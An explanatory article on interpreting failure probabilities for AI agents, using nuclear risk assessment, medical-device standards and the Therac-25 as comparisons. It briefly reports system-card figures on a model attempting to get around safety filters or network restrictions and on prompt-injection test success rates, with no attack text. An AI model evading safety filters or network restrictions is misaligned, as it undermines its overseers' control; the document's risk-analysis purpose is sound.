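# How regulators and deployers should interpret failure probabilities claimed for AI agents

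## What a failure probability says

A failure probability measures how likely a system is to produce a particular bad outcome over a given amount of use. Engineers have used such numbers for decades in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, and developers now publish them for AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or machines, rather than only answering a question as a chatbot does. For example, an agent that pays invoices opens the email, reads the attachment, looks up the supplier, fills in the payment form and sends the money, and the language model decides each step as it goes.

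Many of the published figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic, an American AI company, publishes a report on its testing with each new language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives two typical figures. The first is that during use inside the company, Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions (single stretches of output) that Anthropic monitored. The second comes from tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. No attempt succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios, or in 15 when the language model worked without extended reasoning.

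The press took the zero nearly at face value, judging by the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the figure described an older product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it covers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to cause failures closer to ordinary business, such as unauthorised transactions and lost data.

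Regulators read these figures because the law increasingly requires developers to assess risk, though it mostly does not specify how. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree about what those methods are. Developers therefore choose their own tests and units. Deployers, the organisations that put a developer's agent to work, read the figures for a more practical reason. They have to make decisions such as whether to let the agent send money without a clerk checking first.

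### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company pays 200,000 supplier invoices a year and wants to hand the job to an AI agent. The vendor claims that the agent makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000. If that is true, the company should expect up to 20 wrong payments a year.

Someone has to define "wrong payment" before anyone can check the claim. Money sent to a stranger's account surely counts, but it is less clear whether to count the right amount paid to the right supplier a week late, or a duplicate payment that the supplier refunds. The precisely described outcome is the failure event, and its description can change the probability considerably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that in safety tests generally, the scoring rule defines the event that testers count, so a stricter judge who also flags borderline cases will find a higher rate in the same system.

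The "10,000" needs a unit too. Here the unit is invoices, so the exposure (the unit over which someone states a probability) is one task. The exposure could also be an action, an hour, a mile or a year.

A failure probability also depends on the operating conditions, which are the mix of tasks, users, tools and surroundings in which the system works. An agent that handles neat electronic invoices from forty regular suppliers may do much worse on phone photographs of handwritten ones, or when a fraudster writes in to announce a change of bank details. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls, argue that safety only makes sense in relation to an environment, because everything that can be harmed is in the environment. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and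 propellers, but never software separately from its function in a specific airplane. By that standard, a failure rate for an agent is incomplete unless it specifies the deployer and the workload.

A claim also rests on evidence, which may be test results, operating records or expert judgement. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% comes from automated monitoring of its internal traffic, some of which was tests rather than real work. The figure includes only the attempts the monitor caught, so if the monitor missed half of them, the true rate would be twice the observed one.

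The last term is "risk model", which means the mathematical description of a system from which someone calculates a failure probability. (It never refers to the language model; Jackson and colleagues also keep the two apart.) Suppose the invoice vendor measured 1 error in 1,000 and then added a second check that catches nine errors in ten. Multiplying the measured rate by the one in ten errors that the check misses gives 1 in 10,000. Nobody has observed that rate. It is a model-relative probability, which is correct only if the risk model behind it is correct. Here, the risk model assumes that the second check catches the same share of the agent's actual errors as it did of the errors in the vendor's trial.

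### Per action, per task, per year

The unit of exposure matters because an agent with a low failure probability per action can have a much higher one per task. Suppose the invoice agent takes 20 actions to pay an invoice, any one failed action spoils the payment, and failures are independent. If each action has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 98%, so the failure probability per invoice is about 2%.

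| Claimed rate | Chance that a given invoice goes wrong | Wrong payments to expect in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per action | about 2% | about 3,960 |
| 0.1% per task | 0.1% | 200 |
| 0.1% per year (any wrong payment at all) | about 1 in 200 million | 0.001 |

The number of failures also depends on how many cases an agent handles. In PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), John Landy, the technology chief of a finance-software vendor, warns that a 1% error rate can mean 100 problems a day. An agent with that error rate would produce 100 problems a day if it handled 10,000 cases, but the phrase "99% accurate" does not bring that number to mind.

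A published Anthropic test of coding agents shows the same effect. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with the extra safeguards off. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (about a third). Deployers should use the per-attempt rate if attackers get only one try, and the per-scenario rate if they can keep trying.

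Persistence matters even more when an agent keeps its partial progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, such as acquiring resources of its own. A test record with no successes is evidence about single attempts, but the risk in deployment depends on repeated attempts. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, it can retry from the stage where it failed instead of starting over.

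### Frequency and degree of belief

People use the word "probability" for two different things, and failure claims often slide between them.

One interpretation of a failure probability is as a long-run frequency. On this reading, 1 in 10,000 means that if the agent paid invoices endlessly under unchanged conditions, the share of wrong payments would settle at 0.01%. The failures need not be evenly spaced. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but two could come in the same month. For an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap of 10,000 years is a theoretical concept. The frequency is useful for calculating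 the chance of the event over a period that somebody cares about.

The other kind of probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. It can apply to events that have never happened, and it can change even if the system doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses probability in this sense when it calls some forms of severe hidden misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) "very unlikely". There is no long run of catastrophes to count, so the phrase can only express a judgement. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low", but on 1 September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm low rather than very low. These are different language models, but the reason Anthropic gives for the higher rating is its own increased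 uncertainty after recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In their guide, Siu and colleagues use a pump to explain a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. If an assessor tries to start the pump many times, nobody knows beforehand how many attempts will fail, because the count depends on chance differences between runs. This random variation is called aleatory uncertainty. The pump's underlying failure rate is also unknown, and it remains so even after the trials, since a second series could easily give a different count. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the assessor does not know. Siu and colleagues concede that the line between the two depends partly on how the assessor chooses to describe the system, but they still want assessors to draw it so that a decision-maker can see which quantity is uncertain.

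Suppose the invoice agent's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. The company will then average 20 wrong payments a year, but chance alone will put the count anywhere from about 12 to 29 in roughly 95% of years. Testing can't narrow that range. An auditor who finds 27 wrong payments in a year therefore hasn't shown that the vendor's claim is false, though a count of 60 would very probably mean that it is. Testing can reduce uncertainty about whether the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, because that uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

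### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a vendor tests an agent on 3,000 invoices and it pays every one correctly. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher.

Call the true rate *p*. A single task goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tasks all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. So one can look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

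(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. That leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper confidence bound, which is a limit calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the tests would produce a limit above the true failure rate. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, and it doesn't mean that one should be 95% sure this particular agent's rate is below the limit, because how sure one should be also depends on what one thought of the agent before the test.

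For the vendor's 3,000 clean tasks the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. This is ten times weaker than the claim and allows up to 200 wrong payments a year instead of 20. An agent five times worse than the vendor claims, with 1 wrong payment in 2,000, would still complete 3,000 tasks without an error about 22% of the time. To support 1 in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure (29,956 without the approximation). With one failure, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, and the vendor needs about 47,000 tasks.

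A vendor who wants to demonstrate a failure rate by testing alone needs an agent that is a good deal better than that rate. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing those 30,000 tasks without a failure, even though a claim of 1 in 10,000 would be accurate. An agent that fails a tenth as often has about a 74% chance.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the operating conditions, and either assumption can fail. If the 3,000 test invoices came from only 50 templates, and the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given template, the vendor has in effect run 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%. If the templates are also cleaner than the invoices the deployer actually receives, the bound doesn't apply to those invoices.

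The choice of *n* matters in Anthropic's browser result. Zero successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, while zero in 1,290 attempts gives about 0.23%. The results without safeguards favour counting scenarios, because they suggest that attempts within a scenario are not independent. With extended reasoning on, Anthropic reports that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Those roughly 48 successes all fell within 11 scenarios, whereas independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. Neither bound is a rate for everyday browsing, since professional attackers wrote the injections and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent was sure to see them. Most everyday web pages are not attacks, and real attackers may devise an attack that is not among the 129.

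Some failure rates are too low to verify with any affordable test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proves that, once the number of roughly independent trials is capped, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The invoice vendor can still test its claim, because 30,000 test invoices are expensive but possible. A vendor who stops at 3,000 can still calculate a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a risk model, but the deployer then has to ask how likely the risk model is to be wrong.

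## Nuclear power: accident frequencies built up from component failures

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate failure rates that are too low to test directly. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, roughly twice what all the world's commercial reactors had accumulated by the end of 2012. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the accident rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, because these parts fail often enough to count.

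### From a failed pump to a damaged core

An assessment begins with initiating events, the disturbances that can start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or the loss of outside electricity. Analysts estimate how often each one happens.

Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event. The tree starts from that event and branches at each system that should respond, such as the backup generators or the pumps, according to whether the system works. Each route through the branches is one accident sequence. It ends either with a safe reactor or with core damage, meaning fuel so badly damaged that the radioactive material it releases could harm the public if it escaped from the plant.

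Every branch needs a failure probability, which analysts get from a fault tree. They start with the failure of a whole system and work backward to the smaller failures that could produce it. An "or" gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the failure above, and an "and" gate joins failures that have to happen together. The lowest level consists of events such as a pump failing to start, for which plants have records. Siu and colleagues explain that analysts take component failure rates from operating experience and revise them as new records come in.

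In the last step, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probabilities along each sequence, which gives the frequency of that sequence. They then add the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. A real assessment can have thousands of sequences, but one is enough to show the method.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power 0.05 times a year, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails 1 time in 1,000. Cooling fails only if both pumps do, so the fault tree is a single "and" gate:

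0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The chance of losing both pumps is 1 in a million. Multiplying that by 0.05 gives the frequency of core damage by this route, which is once in 20 million reactor-years.

### Failures with a shared cause

That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Two pumps of the same make, which the same crew services and which stand in the same basement, can fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then

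0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000, which is fifty times the first answer. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third pump of the same kind hardly helps.

| Arrangement | Chance that all pumps fail | Core damage by this route |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, independent | 1 in 1 million | once in 20 million reactor-years |
| Three pumps, independent | 1 in 1 billion | once in 20 billion reactor-years |
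| Two pumps, 5% of failures shared | about 5 in 100,000 | once in about 390,000 reactor-years |
| Three pumps, 5% of failures shared by all | about 5 in 100,000 | once in about 400,000 reactor-years |

Some early estimates left this out. Raju recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. The arithmetic is right if nothing can disable two subsystems together. (The invoice vendor who multiplied an agent's error rate by the share that a second check misses was making the same kind of assumption.)

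The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 1 in 85 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If every generator had been ten times as reliable, the calculated chance would have been about a trillion times smaller, but the tsunami would still have disabled the same 12.

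No competent analyst today would multiply the generators' failure probabilities together like that, and Raju calls the calculation naive. Identifying the shared cause and estimating how often it occurs is harder. If a wave that high arrives once in 1,000 years, the yearly chance of losing the generators is at least about 1 in 1,000, however good the maintenance records are. The pump example has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because shared failures are too rare for most plants to measure the 5% well. The result would be about 1 in 100,000 at 1% and about 1 in 10,000 at 10%.

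### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC sorts these doubts in a standard way. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides epistemic uncertainty about a risk model into three kinds.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input values. Analysts describe each uncertain input by a range of values with a probability for each, and carry the ranges through to the final frequency. When two parts' failure rates are estimated from the same data, multiplying the average rates understates the chance that both fail. Suppose two pumps have the same failure rate, which analysts think is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000, so the average is 1 in 1,000. Even if the pumps share no causes of failure, the chance that both fail is the average of the two squared rates, about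 1.8 in a million. Squaring the average rate gives only 1 in a million. Drouin and colleagues want analysts to check for this effect wherever they use one set of data for several events.

Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the calculation, where experts have not settled on an approach. Examples in the guidance include how coolant pump seals behave after losing cooling, how digital controls fail, and how to treat common-cause failures. Analysts usually choose one approach and rerun the calculation with others to see whether the decision would change. They could also weight the alternatives, but Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical. Analysts can instead adopt a consensus approach, which has a published basis and which specialists have reviewed and widely use. The guidance says this essentially removes the need to deal with the uncertainty. This is convenient for a regulator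 who has to treat applicants alike, but a consensus approach can still be wrong.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the risk model leaves out. Some omissions are known, such as a missing analysis of earthquakes or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. Analysts can add the missing part or calculate a cautious upper limit on its risk to show that it is small. The omitted risk isn't always small. Siu and colleagues describe a 1990 French study which found that the core damage frequency at low power and during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to that at full power. An assessment of full power alone would then give about half the true figure. Analysts can't calculate the risk from omissions nobody has thought of, so the guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

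These three kinds of uncertainty are not covered equally in published figures. According to Siu and colleagues, the ranges published with core damage frequencies typically reflect only parameter uncertainty, and many recent estimates from plant operators have no range. In most of the older studies that did publish one, the 95th percentile was roughly ten or more times the 5th. Such a range shows only how much the estimate would change if the input data were wrong, but a reader could easily assume it covers all three kinds.

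### Why regulators compare means

Siu and colleagues give an example of a plant whose core damage frequency is very uncertain. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the true frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year (1 in a million) and a 95% chance that it is below 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000). The median is 10⁻⁵. The mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the median, because the few high values pull it up. The assessor therefore thinks there is a 76% chance that the true frequency is below the mean.

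The NRC nevertheless compares the mean with its numerical guidelines, because the mean is a single number that rises when the upper end of the range extends higher, even if the median doesn't. Another reason is that, for rare events, the mean is the probability of an accident in the coming year, given the assessor's distribution. For example, if the frequency is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of an accident next year is the average of the two, about 1 in 20,000.

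A mean that reflects only parameter uncertainty does not account for the possibility that the risk model has left out a hazard such as a tsunami. Because high values strongly affect a mean, accounting for even a small chance of a large omission could raise it considerably.

### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

The first comprehensive assessment of this kind, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), drew criticism over its uncertainties. It estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Raju notes that the study also considered it significant that about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had passed without fuel melting. That record is weak evidence for the estimate, because by the rule of three it supports only an upper bound of about one in 67 reactor-years, roughly 300 times the estimated rate.

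In 1977 the NRC commissioned a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable.

The NRC did not give up the method, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania two months later helps explain why. As Siu and colleagues point out, WASH-1400 had argued, against the prevailing view, that a small pipe break could matter more to risk than the large break that designers had planned for. It had also drawn attention to human error. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a stuck valve, which had the effect of a small leak, and the operators misread the situation and cut back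 the emergency cooling. The study had therefore helped identify what could go wrong, even though its overall estimate was unreliable. Similar work on the complete loss of electrical power led the NRC to require in 1988 that plants be able to withstand it for a set time.

### What the accident record can test

Raju mainly argues that the accident record has since refuted the calculated figures. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three designs planned or built in India claimed rates between 1 and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. At the highest of those rates, the expected number of accidents over the same 15,247 reactor-years would be about 0.01. Raju calculates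 a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was that low.

Nobody should take the exponent literally, as Raju also says. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima accidents, so they are not independent evidence, although counting each one is right for an average per reactor-year. But counting them as one accident still gives a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸, so the vendors' figures clearly do not describe the reactors that produced this record.

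The vendors did not say that they did, however. Two of the three designs, the French EPR and the American AP1000, had not operated anywhere by the end of 2012. This is close to the NRC's reply, which Siu and colleagues set out. Past accidents can predict future ones only if the reactors are exchangeable, meaning alike enough that the record of some can be used to predict others. They argue that reactors differ too much in design, site and operation, and that plants have changed a great deal since the early accidents. (A vendor who replaces the language model inside an invoice agent raises the same question about the old agent's record.)

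Raju anticipates the point about improvement with a second calculation, in which reactors become safer as the industry gains experience. The vendors' figures still come out as extremely improbable. But this calculation assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors, while the gap between the record and the vendors' figures is between about 700 and 5,000, so it rules out most of the claimed improvement by assumption. The argument still supports a narrower but important conclusion, that a vendor who claims a thousandfold improvement needs evidence for it. The main evidence on offer is the risk model. Observation won't settle the matter, because supporting a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million accident-free reactor-years, or about 75,000 years with 400 reactors.

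The NRC's argument also has weaknesses. Siu and colleagues support it partly with the more than tenfold differences in core damage frequency between US plants, but those differences come from the assessments whose reliability is in dispute. One could also use the argument to set aside any record, however bad, since every major accident leads to changes. Siu and colleagues do accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when there is a large gap between the record and the calculations.

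One test of the calculated frequencies doesn't require exchangeability. It adds up each plant's own frequency over its years of operation to get the expected number of accidents. For US plants, the average of recent estimates is about 5 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, which predicts about 0.2 accidents over the roughly 3,840 reactor-years accumulated by 2013. There was one, at Three Mile Island. A rate that low would produce at least one accident about 17% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against the assessments but doesn't refute them. Assessments from the mid-1990s gave a higher rate, about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, which makes one accident less surprising.

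Siu and colleagues estimate from US accident data alone that there are 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about six times the average of the plants' own calculations. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 1 in 100,000 and 8 in 10,000, so the calculated average falls within the range. They warn that with so few accidents, the estimate depends heavily on what the assessor assumes before looking at the data. With another of the standard starting assumptions they list, the same single accident gives a range of about 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which puts the calculated average at the very bottom. One accident is too little data to distinguish well between a rate of 1 in 20,000 and one of 1 in 2,000.

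The assessments have been more accurate where there is more data. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies found component failure rates generally consistent with operating experience. The calculated reliability of whole systems also agreed reasonably well with the records for four of the five types compared; the fifth had too little data. Some early expert guesses about the frequency of initiating events even turned out too high. These results are good evidence for the lower parts of the fault trees, but much weaker evidence for estimates of a rare flood that disables many systems at once.

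Aviation offers a cleaner test, because the estimate and the operating record concern the same aircraft. Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate, the chance of two or more such events in that time was about 1 in 74,000.

Raju also looks at what reactor suppliers do when their own money is at stake. India capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. At the claimed rate of 1 in 10 million, a fair premium to insure that sum would be 2,500 rupees a year, about $40 at the time. The suppliers still resisted accepting liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, but even for $200 billion of damage, a high estimate for Fukushima, the fair premium would be only $20,000 a year. Their resistance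 suggests that they weren't willing to rely on the industry's figures, though it doesn't prove that the industry disbelieves them, since a supplier can have other reasons to avoid lawsuits.

### Why changes in risk are easier to trust

Regulators often need to know only whether a proposed change would make a plant more dangerous. Suppose an operator wants to keep a pump out of service for longer repairs. Analysts calculate the difference in core damage frequency with and without the change. If the risk model leaves out earthquakes that would add 2 in 100,000 to both totals, the omission doesn't affect the difference. Siu and colleagues therefore consider the difference less sensitive to many uncertainties than either total. The NRC's guidelines treat an increase of up to 1 in a million per reactor-year as small.

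The pump example shows how well this can work. Adding a third pump lowers the chance of losing all cooling by about 1.0 in a million if the pumps are independent, and by about 0.9 in a million if 5% of failures are shared. The two risk models' estimates of this benefit differ by only about 10%, although their estimates of the chance of losing all cooling with two pumps differ fiftyfold.

The errors do not cancel when the change affects something the risk model gets wrong. Suppose the operator installs the same new control software on both pumps, and the share of pump failures that have a common cause rises from 5% to 10%. The chance of losing both pumps doubles, from about 5 to about 10 in 100,000, but a risk model that treats the pumps as independent would show no change.

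### What Part 53 asks for

The NRC's newest licensing rule, known as Part 53, gives calculated risk a large role in licensing decisions but does not make it the only basis for them. The rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can still choose the older, more prescriptive licensing routes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

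The rule's section on analysis (eCFR's *Analysis requirements*) calls for a probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic risk evaluations, or a combination. Applicants must use the results, alongside other accepted engineering methods, to help determine which accidents the design has to address, how important each piece of equipment is to safety, and whether the layers of protection are adequate. The plant's owner must keep the analysis up to date and revise it at least every five years.

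Part 53 also requires an analysis of design-basis accidents that does not depend on their probability. The applicant postulates an accident, assumes that only the designated safety equipment and specified human actions are available, and uses conservative assumptions to show that the plant meets the safety criteria. This requirement applies even if the plant's overall calculated accident frequency is very low.

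The rule sets no numerical limit on overall risk. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant's "comprehensive risk metrics" to meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. Some commenters on the draft wanted a number, and others complained that the requirement was too vague. The NRC (2026) responded that applicants need flexibility because reactor types differ. For a molten salt reactor, whose fuel may already be liquid, "core damage" may have no useful meaning.

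Applicants may use the NRC's existing health objectives. For an average person living near a plant, these limit the added risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk from other accidents. They set a similar limit for cancer deaths. Applicants may also propose other measures and targets, subject to approval. This makes room for new designs, but it could leave regulators unable to compare two plants' figures directly. The NRC maintains that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

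Part 53 handles the remaining doubt partly through defence in depth. Its definitions, as Lexaris reproduces them, describe this as two or more independent and redundant layers of protection, meant to "compensate for uncertainties" so that a plant never relies exclusively on one layer, however robust. An applicant still has to show that the layers are independent, which takes more than counting backup generators.

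## Medical devices: estimated harm, and software assumed to fail

Medical device manufacturers estimate the risk from the failure of a physical part much as nuclear analysts do, by multiplying probabilities along a chain of events. Under the main standards for software, they instead assume that the software will fail and estimate only what happens next.

The general standard for the risks of medical devices is ISO 14971, whose current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), was confirmed by ISO in March 2025. It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so each manufacturer chooses its own criteria. The companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), advises manufacturers to choose them before assessing any risks, because otherwise the results could influence the criteria.

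### Two probabilities for one harm

The guidance suggests splitting the probability of harm into two factors, P1 × P2. P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, meaning one that exposes people to a danger. P2 is the chance that this situation then injures someone.

India's edition of the guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), gives the example of a device with a live wire under its cover. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1). A user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), then removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these probabilities gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2 depends on the injury.

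| Harm | P1 | P2 | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Burn | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The guidance calls the events in such a chain independent. But cracked insulation is surely more likely to fall off than sound insulation, so the 0.1 only makes sense as the probability that it falls off once it has cracked. The example's probabilities also have no stated exposure, although the guidance allows a probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population.

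If the manufacturer can estimate only one of the two probabilities, it can set the other to 1. The chance of death from the live wire would then be at most 1 in 100,000 if P2 is unknown, or at most 1 in 1,000 if P1 is unknown. According to the guidance, this is useful when the result is clearly negligible or clearly too high. A result in between mostly shows that the manufacturer needs better data.

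Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The guidance mentions software failure, sabotage and poorly understood new hazards as cases where this is difficult. Without an estimate, the manufacturer has to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone, and should concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation or stopping it from injuring anyone. Under the guidance, a qualitative expert judgement is preferable to a highly uncertain number, even when a rough estimate is possible.

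### Why software gets a probability of 1

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain device software. The current text is the 2006 edition as amended by IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). IEC abandoned a later draft revision. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes the rule that remains in the amended text: "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1".

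The reason is that software doesn't wear out. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to software, explains that software failures are systematic rather than random, and that nobody can estimate their probability accurately. In one of ISO's examples, a database that wasn't programmed to handle being full works perfectly until it fills up, and then may overwrite old data. The chance that it fails next week is therefore the chance that it fills up next week, which depends more on the hospital than on the program. To estimate that chance, the manufacturer would also have to know about the fault, and could then fix it instead.

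The estimated probability then covers only what happens after the software fails. A template from OpenRegulatory, another consultancy, gives the example of software that wrongly predicts whether someone has Covid. Given a wrong prediction, the template puts the chance that an infected user believes they are healthy at 1%, an estimate that could be based on how common Covid is among the users. Another probability is the chance that the disease then gets worse. Both probabilities are about patients, and a manufacturer can estimate them from medical data.

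The same reasoning determines how carefully the manufacturer has to develop the software. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, lists three classes: A if no injury is possible, B if only non-serious injury is possible, and C if death or serious injury is. Software starts in class C by default. To argue for a lower class, the manufacturer can count only safeguards outside the software.

For the invoice agent, such a rule would set the chance of a wrong payment to 1. If the bank blocks 90% of wrong payments and the company recovers half of the rest, 5% of wrong payments end in a loss. That figure helps the company decide whether the bank's check is good enough, but it doesn't predict how many losses the company will have in a year. The vendor's own second check would not count as a safeguard if it is part of the same software.

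The Johner Institute objects that manufacturers can't reasonably assume a 100% probability of software failure, because the resulting risk would usually be unacceptable, and says they should estimate the actual probability of a defect instead. This objection is strong if the assumption determines whether a device may be sold, but much weaker if it only determines how much care the developer takes and where to put a safeguard. In the second case, overestimating the probability costs money but doesn't keep a useful device off the market.

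### The Therac-25

The best-known example supporting the cautious rule is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical parts that stop the beam if the machine is in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a fault tree that AECL used to analyse the machine's safety in March 1983. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 4 in a billion, to "Computer selects wrong mode". Its report justified neither number. AECL left out any remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and considered only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or by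 random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

AECL installed eleven machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment dose is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
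| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Scarring and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of related complications in April |

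At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, only part of the software registered the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which use roughly 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them that the correction had to be typed quickly.

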